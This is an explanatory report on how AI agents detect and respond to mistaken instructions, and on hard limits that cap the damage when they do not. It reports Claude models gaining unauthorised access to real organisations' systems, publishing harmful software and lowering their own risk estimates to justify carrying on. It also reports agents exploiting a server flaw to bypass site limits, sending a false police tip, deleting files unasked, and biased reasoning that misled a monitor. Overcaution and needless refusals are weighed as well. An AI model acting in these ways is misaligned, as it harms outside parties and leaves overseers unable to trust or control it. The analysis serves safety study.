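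It isn't clear how much of this came from models getting better at noticing. According to Arena, where the benchmark's author works, three AI models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance, and they agree about 80% of the time. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the method, argues that the scores heavily reward outright refusal. A model that recognised the nonsense and tried to rescue a sensible question from it could therefore score worse than one that refused. One company's models also led the benchmark while its rivals were improving rapidly at other things, which suggests that training choices matter as much as general ability.

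*RPCBench* (2026) tests requests for recommendations that contain a flawed premise. Eleven models noticed the flaw about 52% of the time on average. Once they noticed it, most could locate it and choose a reasonable response, so their main weakness was noticing the flaw, as it was for Sonnet 4.6 in the iCloud and database cases. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models, two of them with freely downloadable weights, ranked highest overall, ahead of strong proprietary models, so the ranking did not follow general capability.

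A factual error in a request for a film or a pair of shoes is easier for a model to recognise than most errors that matter in an office, because its training often covers the relevant facts. The training of the shop's agent, for example, doesn't cover how many parcels were late in November.

### Finding out what the operator left out

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for cases where the project contains evidence that the instruction is wrong. In their running example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice.

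Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements. The opening instruction states at most two, and reviewers checked that an agent could discover the rest from the code, the records or experiments. The agent can also question a simulated user. For comparison, the same models also received instructions that listed all five requirements.

Success rates for eight leading models were between 53 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. The models could do the work when told what it involved, so the drop came from failing to find that out themselves. Most agents that failed fixed the case the user had mentioned without finding the general rule, never opened the record that would have resolved the question, or ignored evidence in the output of their own test runs.

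Success required meeting all five requirements, so an agent that found four scored the same as one that found none. Even so, the drop is much larger than the harm rates in ROGUE-AI might suggest, probably partly because ROGUE-AI counts only failures that caused the reported harm, while this benchmark counts every omission. Telling a model to treat the request as evidence rather than a complete specification raised scores by 16 to 34 points. Operators can get some, but not most, of the benefit of a more attentive agent by asking for it.

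### When agents ask

If no file contains the answer, an agent can get it only by asking the operator. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested when agents do this. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether the work affected something small or something shared by many people. The agents ran without human approval.

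Agents did the most damage when the target was vague. When the instruction named one specific object, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted ended safely. When the description was at its vaguest and fitted several objects, only 9% did, and in 75% the agent acted on a wrong object. Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but they acted about as often on shared or live systems (64% of the time) as on contained ones (65.5%).

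Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas danger does not. If that is right, a precise but mistaken instruction is harder for an agent to handle than any of the instructions in their study, because the exact name of the wrong branch, or £20 typed instead of £15, does not prompt a question.

How often an agent asked also depended on the model's training and the program around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38% of runs with one program and 45% with another, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in under 2%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs inside the company's own program and 11% inside OpenCode, an open-source alternative. Because DeepSeek-V4 acted more often than any other model, it had the highest rates of both safe successes and wrong targets among the five combinations of model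 and program. A test that counted only successes would have ranked it first. Most of these models are small or older, so the rates may not apply to current flagships.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He also quotes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Astra scored four times as high as any earlier model on alignment, largely because it asked permission before acting on healthcare and insurance tasks. A model can apparently be good at solving hard problems and asking permission yet still be poor at understanding requests, though the evidence that Astra misunderstands its users is one reviewer's judgement rather than a measurement.

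### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

An agent that fills gaps in its knowledge with guesses is unlikely to report that something in an instruction seems wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this habit with factual questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the firm's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. A model that gave a wrong answer whenever it didn't know the right one, instead of declining, would score 100%.

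The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than its predecessor but had the same hallucination rate, 88%. When it couldn't answer a question correctly, it was no more likely than the older model to say so.

By autumn 2026 several companies had made large improvements. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. On a revised test, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

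The most accurate model still isn't necessarily the one that guesses least. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 68%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It therefore guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

These figures are only indirect evidence about wrong instructions. A model may reliably report when it lacks a fact, but to an agent given the wrong customer list, nothing appears to be missing.

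### False alarms

The useful measure of an agent is how well its objections distinguish wrong instructions from right ones, since it could catch every wrong one by questioning them all. Because wrong instructions are rare, even a good agent will raise most of its objections to right ones.

Suppose that 1 instruction in 1,000 is wrong, and that an agent flags 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Out of 100,000 instructions, 100 are wrong and the agent flags 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 that are right. Of the 2,088 flags, only 90 are correct, or about 4%. In general:

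share of flags that are correct = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of instructions that are wrong, d is the share of wrong instructions the agent flags, and f is the share of correct instructions it flags.

| Wrong instructions | Wrong ones flagged | Right ones flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 31% |
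| 1 in 50 | 90% | 2% | 48% |

Catching nearly every mistake barely raises the share of an agent's alarms that are real, because false alarms still far outnumber real ones. Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises that share much more, as does limiting the agent's questions to work where mistakes are common, such as customer lists assembled by hand.

Reading the flags would still be worthwhile. If each takes £1 of a manager's time, the shop pays about £23 for every mistake it finds, and a single mistake could cost £800,000. But it is hard to keep the manager's attention when there are 22 false alarms for every real one, because a manager who dismisses every flag unread will be right 96% of the time. The person reading a flag has often written the instruction too, and will have learned that the flags are nearly always wrong.

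Suppose the manager's chance of acting on a correct flag falls to 5%, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command after fifty requests. The agent flags 90% of wrong instructions, but the manager stops only 4.5% of all wrong instructions. If another agent flagged 60% of the wrong instructions and 0.1% of the right ones, about 38% of its flags would be correct. If the manager took those flags seriously and acted on half of the correct ones, 30% of wrong instructions would be stopped. The figures for the manager are assumptions, but they show how an agent that misses more wrong instructions could give better protection.

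Telling an agent to be more suspicious does not replace better judgement, because the agent can end up objecting to sound instructions too. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (July 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 questions with a false premise and 120 sound ones, and told it to challenge false premises. The model contested 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, and in one case denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. At those rates, if 1 question in 1,000 had a false premise, only about 1 objection in 770 would be correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a larger model, showed a milder version of the same fault as the reviewer in a trial of ROGUE-AI's own quality checks. It rejected all 8 faulty replications, but also 11 of the 18 sound ones.

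Training can, however, improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask clarifying questions, produced a model that asked a question in response to 86% of vague instructions and was right 84% of the time about whether a question was needed. Other methods that produced a similar number of questions differed considerably in how often those questions were necessary.

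An agent that has found evidence of a mistake can also write warnings that are quicker to judge. A manager who reads "This list has 40,000 names, but the delivery records show 400 late parcels" can see the problem within seconds. "Are you sure about the £20?" gives no evidence to check, and a manager who typed the wrong amount without realising it will probably say yes.

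## What agents do once they have reason to doubt an instruction

Detecting a wrong instruction protects the operator only if the agent then responds well. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, some models noticed that an instruction looked wrong and still carried it out, even after a warning about the hazard.

### Four possible responses

Suppose the shop's agent has the list of 40,000 customers and sees in the delivery records that 400 parcels were late. It can continue, ask the manager, stop, or do what it thinks the manager meant and credit only the customers whose parcels were late.

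Continuing causes no delay and is often right. The manager may have decided to credit every customer as a goodwill gesture, and most of an agent's doubts are false alarms. But if the list is wrong, the shop gives away £792,000 by mistake. Mentioning the doubt in a final summary hardly helps, because the manager reads it after the money has gone.

The agent can ask the manager, who is the only person who knows what the list was for. But the work has to wait for the answer, and every needless question makes the manager less likely to read the next one carefully.

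Stopping protects the shop even when nobody answers. It works best before the agent issues the first credit. If the agent stops after 15,000 credits, whoever restarts the job may pay those customers twice. Stopping can also do harm when the work is urgent, such as restoring a failed payment system.

If the agent credits only the 400 and that is what the manager meant, the manager gets the right result without an interruption. If the manager meant everyone, the agent has disobeyed a sound instruction. Even a correct guess causes trouble if the agent doesn't report it, because the wrong file stays in use and the next agent may not notice the error.

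### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the instruction is wrong, L is the loss if the agent carries it out, and C is the cost of waiting for an answer, including the manager's time. With a 2% chance of error and $300,000 at stake, asking is worth up to $6,000. If the question costs $200, the agent should ask.

The rule fails when the agent misjudges either the chance of error or the amount at stake. If it puts the chance of error at 0.05% instead of 2%, it values the question at $150 and proceeds without asking, saving $200 at an expected cost of $6,000. If it gets the chance right but thinks only $5,000 is at stake, it values the question at $100 and again doesn't ask. One false belief can lower both estimates. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment, which made the action look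 both harmless and correct.

An agent can also overestimate the value of asking. If the manager has only a 5% chance of spotting the error when asked, the question is worth $300 rather than $6,000.

Sometimes nobody is there to reply. Suppose each hour of delay costs $500. A question answered in half an hour costs $250, but one sent at 6 p.m. and read at 9 a.m. costs $7,500. Under the rule, the agent would therefore go ahead overnight with an order it would have questioned by day. The shop's agent would do better to credit the 400 customers who appear in both the list and the records and leave the rest until morning.

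Overriding an instruction requires far more confidence than asking about it. Suppose that following a wrong instruction and overriding a sound one each cost $300,000. Overriding then beats continuing only if the instruction is more likely wrong than right. If a question costs $200 and always gets a correct answer, asking beats both whenever the chance that the instruction is wrong is between about 0.07% and 99.93%.

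### When disobedience serves the person better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) when a robot does better by acting on what it thinks its owner wants than by obeying. In their model, a person repeatedly orders one of several actions. Each action has features, such as its price or speed, and its value is the sum of those features weighted by how much the person cares about each. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders a worse action by mistake. The chance of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value ÷ β), so a larger β means more mistakes. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it estimates them from the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

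Milli and colleagues define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as

Δ = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the ordered action

For a robot that always obeys, Δ is zero. A robot with a correct model of the person can't do worse on average, because following the order is always one of its options. It does better unless the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains, but it learns more slowly because each order reveals less about the weights.

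As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are the best choice. By then, being given an order is no extra reason for the robot to act, which is a problem if its model of the person is wrong.

In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, robots whose models left out some of the features could do worse than a robot that always obeyed, and they disobeyed more than they should have. If the shop's agent knows that the manager cares about compensating late deliveries and controlling costs, but doesn't know that the manager also cares about goodwill, every generous order looks like a mistake and the agent "corrects" it. An obedient agent would have benefited from the manager's knowledge without needing to understand it. This is a precise form of Yudkowsky's objection that people can botch an instruction to "do what I mean".

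Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm than missing ones. Robots with extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many possible motives to consider rather than too few.

They also devised a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one taken alone, whether it would have chosen to follow it. The check uses maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the weights that make the order most probable. Some set of weights usually makes a single order sensible, so a robot using this method should follow almost any first order. If the robot finds that it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check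 when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should meanwhile "err on the side of obedience". That advice suits their model, in which the robot can only obey or override an order and cannot ask a question. Each round is also independent of the last, so no action can ruin later rounds. Obeying an order to delete a live database is not cautious, so an agent that doubts such an order should ask or stop.

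Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, replied later in 2017 with examples in which a programmer describes the person's possible preferences incorrectly, and the robot then has no reason to obey even a command to shut down. He argued for systems that would still shut down even if most of their model was wrong, as long as one small, verified component worked.

Results from language models support both sides of the theory. The coding agents tested by Liu and colleagues did better when told to treat a request as evidence of what the user wanted, which is how Milli's robot treats an order. Security tests at Anthropic show what can happen when agents misunderstand their situation.

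### A false statement in Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises, built by an outside company, in which they had to find secret information on a fictional target's computers. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but this was false because of a misconfiguration. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to access.

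The models worked for 10 to 34 hours without the security safeguards in Anthropic's released products. No person took part during the runs, so the models had nobody to ask.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library and later entered a company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept calling its surroundings a simulation. To test whether the model could read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each output from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly said that the system was real in about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but its earlier conclusions and actions seem to have changed how it interpreted new evidence.

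Anthropic then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the target system was real. The model said the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% with or without the stronger evidence. It abandoned its original route every time only when told outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

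The rule for asking fails if an agent's estimate of the risk depends on what it already wants to do. For example, when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most. Across the cases in which it admitted some chance of real harm, the same challenge led it to withdraw the admission 56% of the time and to stop or scale back only 7% of the time.

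Reminders had less effect on Mythos 5 the longer it had been working since receiving them. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting the task to the named systems, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next action, but in 40% if it came three steps earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Further evidence that the company was real had no effect, and the model still engaged with the company's system in about two thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, mostly limited to reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model raised the question of whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of replays.

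In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. The operational failures and the models' recklessness were both necessary causes, because a properly isolated environment would have kept the models from reaching anyone, and a more careful model would have stopped when the evidence contradicted its instructions. The replay figures are less certain than the events, because other AI models simulated some of the surroundings and graded most of the results.

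The biased reasoning also misled a program that Anthropic uses to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The program flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, so a reviewer that sees an agent's excuses may accept them.

### Working around restrictions

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models on outside websites. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company describes most of them as persistence, meaning that a model couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, when a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to complete its calculations.

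In most of these cases the agents departed from sound instructions, but the habit of treating errors as obstacles also matters when an instruction is wrong. An error message or a refused login is often the first sign of a mistaken instruction, and an agent that only tries to get past it loses its best reason to ask whether the instruction is right.

In other cases, the agent showed little sign of doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In a separate task, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks it was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as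 spam. Anthropic said in a report that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", as quoted in Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

### Permission to stop

Agents seem to persist partly because they have no acceptable way to give up. In one of the four security incidents, an internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule, and it went looking for other targets. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that if the environment failed, the model could end the task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. The model ended the task within four steps in every replay that began just after the target disappeared, but within ten steps in 40% of replays that began later, while it was debating whether the internet was real.

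Without that permission, the model stopped largely by chance. It backed off in the original run after recognising a real company's name, but it did so within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a command for abandoning its task, and used it after accidentally making its target unreachable. The command failed because of a configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but also went on to enter an outside organisation's system. An operator can give an agent permission to stop in a sentence or two, but the command for stopping also has to work.

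### Training agents to pause

System cards, the documents AI companies publish with new models, report fewer destructive actions with most recent releases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a failure rate of 0.8% on one test of such actions, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A second test used real coding sessions in which a model had deleted files or ended running jobs without permission. According to *Claude Code*, a companion summary, the testers cut each session off just before the destructive step and had the model being tested continue from there. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

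The second test starts from sessions that had already gone wrong, so its rates ought to be higher. The rates also fit the finding that models are less likely to stop once they have started a course of action. An operator who relied on the 0.8% figure would underestimate the risk late in a long job.

Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially less prone to both reckless actions and needless refusals. Mythos 5, a later model, still sometimes acted recklessly to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, so better detection would not have helped in those cases.

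Anthropic simulated the security incidents to compare its models. In an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures may exaggerate the danger, because the newer models took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

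OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra never tried to get round the automatic review of its actions, while Sol tried 5% of the time. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

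Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 is the best evidence that training affects whether a model stops. Anthropic trained one version partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on those tasks rewarded it only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained a second version without those tasks and penalized it for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

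Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of such tasks. Another model then scored how far the copy bent evidence or rules to justify carrying on, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment doesn't show what the penalty for questions did, because the two original versions differed in both the tasks and the penalty. But a company that trains a model to ask less often, because users dislike interruptions, risks removing some of the questions that would have caught a mistake.

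In October Anthropic also began removing or fixing training tasks that reward models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

An agent can be more cautious without refusing more requests. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model and tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. But tests of needless refusal mostly use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions on sensitive subjects. An agent could pass them all and still halt every month to query a correct list of late parcels. To measure how often this happens, a tester would have to give agents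 ordinary work with sound instructions and count how often they stopped or asked questions without good reason.

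## Limits on damage that do not depend on the agent's judgement

Sometimes neither the manager nor the agent notices a mistake, such as typing £20 instead of £15. Only the systems around the agent can then limit the loss. The ledger can reject credits beyond a certain number even if nobody has noticed a problem.

A hard limit is a technical restriction that neither the agent nor the person giving the order can override at the time. A soft warning is an alert that the person or agent receiving it can dismiss, so its effect still depends on their judgement.

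### What each control does to the loss

Each control reduces some part of the loss formula. In the earlier example, the firm's agent has a login for five regional ledgers of 10,000 records each. Each wrong change costs $20, staff need 40 minutes to stop the work, and a wrong instruction costs $480,000. The table shows the loss if the firm adds one control and changes nothing else.

| Control | Example | What it reduces | Loss |
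|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Login for one ledger | Exposure | $200,000 |
| Size limit | 500 changes a day | Exposure | $10,000 |
| Rate limit | 30 changes a minute | Loss per minute | $24,000 |
| Release in stages | Check after the first 50 changes | Exposure before the check | $1,000 if the check catches the mistake |
| Automatic halt | Stop one second after the 60th suspicious change | Time to stop | $1,400 |
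| Reversible changes | Staff can restore nine records in ten at no cost | Cost of each wrong change | $48,000 |

The narrow login prevents the least damage here because the agent can still ruin a whole ledger. But it protects the other four ledgers from mistakes that a limit based on a count would not stop. If the size limit counts commands, for example, deleting an entire ledger uses only one of the day's 500.

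Backups that the agent can't reach matter most for deletions. If the agent deletes all the data, the organisation loses only what has changed since the last backup, plus the use of the data until staff restore it.

Releasing work in stages limits damage without relying on the agent's judgement, but only if somebody checks the first batch and that batch resembles the rest. If 10% of the records on a list are wrong, a random batch of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong record. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 64%. Atlassian's first run, on 30 sites, included none of the wrong identifiers.

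### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had several of these controls when a trader made one of the largest typing errors on record. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the mistyped order through each layer of the bank's systems.

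On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the bank received a request to sell futures contracts on a world share index. A trader set out to offset part of the bank's risk by selling $58 million of European shares. A tool for choosing which shares to include was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. The system had one field for the sale's dollar value and another for the number of units of the index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended sale.

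A separate fault hid the error. The trader checked the size of the sale in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system had substituted −1 for the price, so the field showed minus 58 million, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 notices of hard limits, and the rest were soft warnings. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, applied to any basket worth more than $100 million and should have displayed the basket's total value. It depended on the same price feed, so it displayed a message that the total could not be found. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them. A final box then showed the correct value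 of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The hard limits had stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, more than half of the basket. They blocked any single order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. The other 291 orders were each small enough to pass, and no hard limit applied to their total. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have stopped the entire basket. A hard limit based on each share's normal trading volume would also have stopped it, but the bank applied that limit only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms.

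Citigroup's electronic trading system rejected seven more orders, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that divided each order into small portions to sell over the rest of the day. As it sold, four automatic checks suspended 242 of the 284 orders, worth $163 billion. One of these checks suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15%. The bank had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 15% the check caught only eight orders.

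The staff assigned to watch for such errors missed this one. The team that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts in six seconds but did not escalate them. Its staff called other desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

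At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly, and noticed a large and growing position in European shares that should not have been there. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside Britain had briefly fallen by just over 4%.

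### What selling slowly achieved

The $1.4 billion sold was less than 1% of the $189 billion the algorithm received. The slow pace of selling probably accounts for most of the shortfall. The algorithm ran for about 14 minutes, with roughly seven and a half hours of trading remaining. At an even pace, it would have sold about 3% of the total in that time, or nearly $6 billion. The suspended orders probably explain much of the difference between that figure and the $1.4 billion. This estimate is rough because trading volume varies through the day and neither regulator published the time of each suspension.

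Without pacing, stopping the algorithm after 14 minutes might have saved very little. The program in the 2010 flash crash finished selling $4.1 billion of futures in about 20 minutes. Citigroup's algorithm sold slowly enough for a lucky discovery to prevent most of the damage. But pacing could not end the sale, and nothing had suspended another 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, before the trader cancelled them.

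### Changes after incidents

Within 11 days, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard limit on London baskets, cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, and returned the price threshold to 5%. The new basket limit is still almost 70 times the sale the trader intended. A limit that high prevents disasters but allows many ordinary mistakes, such as typing one extra zero.

AWS changed the tool behind its 2017 storage outage to remove servers more slowly, which gives staff more time to react. The tool also blocks any removal that would take part of the service below the minimum capacity it needs. Because this limit applies to the remaining capacity rather than the size of each command, it stops a series of small removals as well as one large one. The engineer also doesn't have to know which services depend on which servers. AWS also brought forward work to divide its storage service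 into smaller "cells", so that a fault affects fewer systems and staff can restart each cell faster.

Railway, the company that hosted the PocketOS database, gave customers who deleted a storage volume on its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions made through the API, the interface used by software, including agents, took effect immediately. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked Railway to recover a volume that had disappeared on 13 April 2026, and an employee replied that the recovery period covered only the website.

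After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay on volume deletion to the API. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), this prevents an "overeager agent" from destroying data with a single request. Abdelwahab adds that the company now also delays deletion of the backups.

The delay works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed well within 48 hours, but if an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the data disappears at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before an ordinary office opens. A firm that nobody watches at weekends would need a delay of at least 63 hours, and more over a public holiday. Keeping data a little longer is usually cheap. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer complained that deletions seemed to have no effect, but the volume was in its 48-hour retention period and cost about two cents a month.

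The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. To explain why the checks must come first, the SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent $720 million of orders.

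The rule also requires the broker, with few exceptions, to have "direct and exclusive control" of the limits, so a customer can't relax them to let an order through. Before the rule, some brokers relied on assurances from customers that the customers had their own controls. The broker's chief executive must now certify every year that the controls comply.

### Do hard limits work?

Citigroup's basket order allows an unusually direct comparison of hard limits and soft warnings, because it met both within the same minute. Only the hard limits stopped any of the order, blocking $248 billion. For AI agents, the clearest evidence comes from a reconstruction of the Replit incident, in which a temporary database kept the live records safe in every session.

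The market access rule is harder to judge. Knight Capital and other brokers had losses after it took effect, so adopting a rule does not guarantee that firms install working limits. But enforcement cases cover only the failures, because there is usually no incident to report when a limit blocks a bad order.

Many hospitals use "smart" infusion pumps, which compare the dose a nurse enters with limits for that drug. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review of research up to 2019, cites one study in which drug errors involving infusions fell by 80%. In another, pumps in an adult intensive care unit prevented 1,136 errors over two years, 74 of them among the most severe.

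*Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a survey of one hospital from which Husch and colleagues reached a much less favourable estimate. They found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong medication, and estimated that pumps with built-in limits, used on their own, would have prevented only one of these errors. The results are compatible if most errors are modest, because limits can miss those and still prevent the worst ones. A pump can block a tenfold overdose, but its limits will not stop a dose that is normal for the drug and wrong for the patient.

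Weak study designs may also explain some of the enthusiasm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of warnings shown to doctors, found that prescribing improved in 50 of 56 before-and-after or time-series studies, but in 8 of 13 randomised trials. Only three of those trials reported what happened to patients, and two of the three found a benefit. Most of the evidence on infusion pumps deserves similar caution.

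### The price of slowing down

A rate limit slows correct jobs as well as the occasional wrong one. At 600 changes a minute, the firm's agent can make 10,000 legitimate changes in under 17 minutes. With a limit of 30 a minute, it needs more than five and a half hours, and with a limit of 500 a day, it needs 20 days.

Brokers raised the same objection to the market access rule, and trading firms did lose some speed. But Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that the market as a whole benefited. The checks delayed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Firms offering to buy and sell shares then had more time to update their prices when news arrived, and trading became cheaper for everyone else. This result may not carry over to offices, because speed in trading is valuable largely for reaching a price before somebody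 else does, while an agent that corrects customer records faster usually doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage.

The checks also cost money to install. The SEC estimated that a broker hiring an outside company would spend an average of about $35,000 to develop the technology, but two firms that commented on the proposal expected outside systems to cost more than $1 million or $2 million a year. Even the higher figures are small compared with Citigroup's $48 million loss, although most brokers will never make an error that large.

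A hard limit can also cause a loss by stopping half of a job. In May 2018 a client of Citigroup wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it into two orders and resubmitted it, but noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without a matching sale, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. When steps depend on one another, a limit should accept or reject them together.

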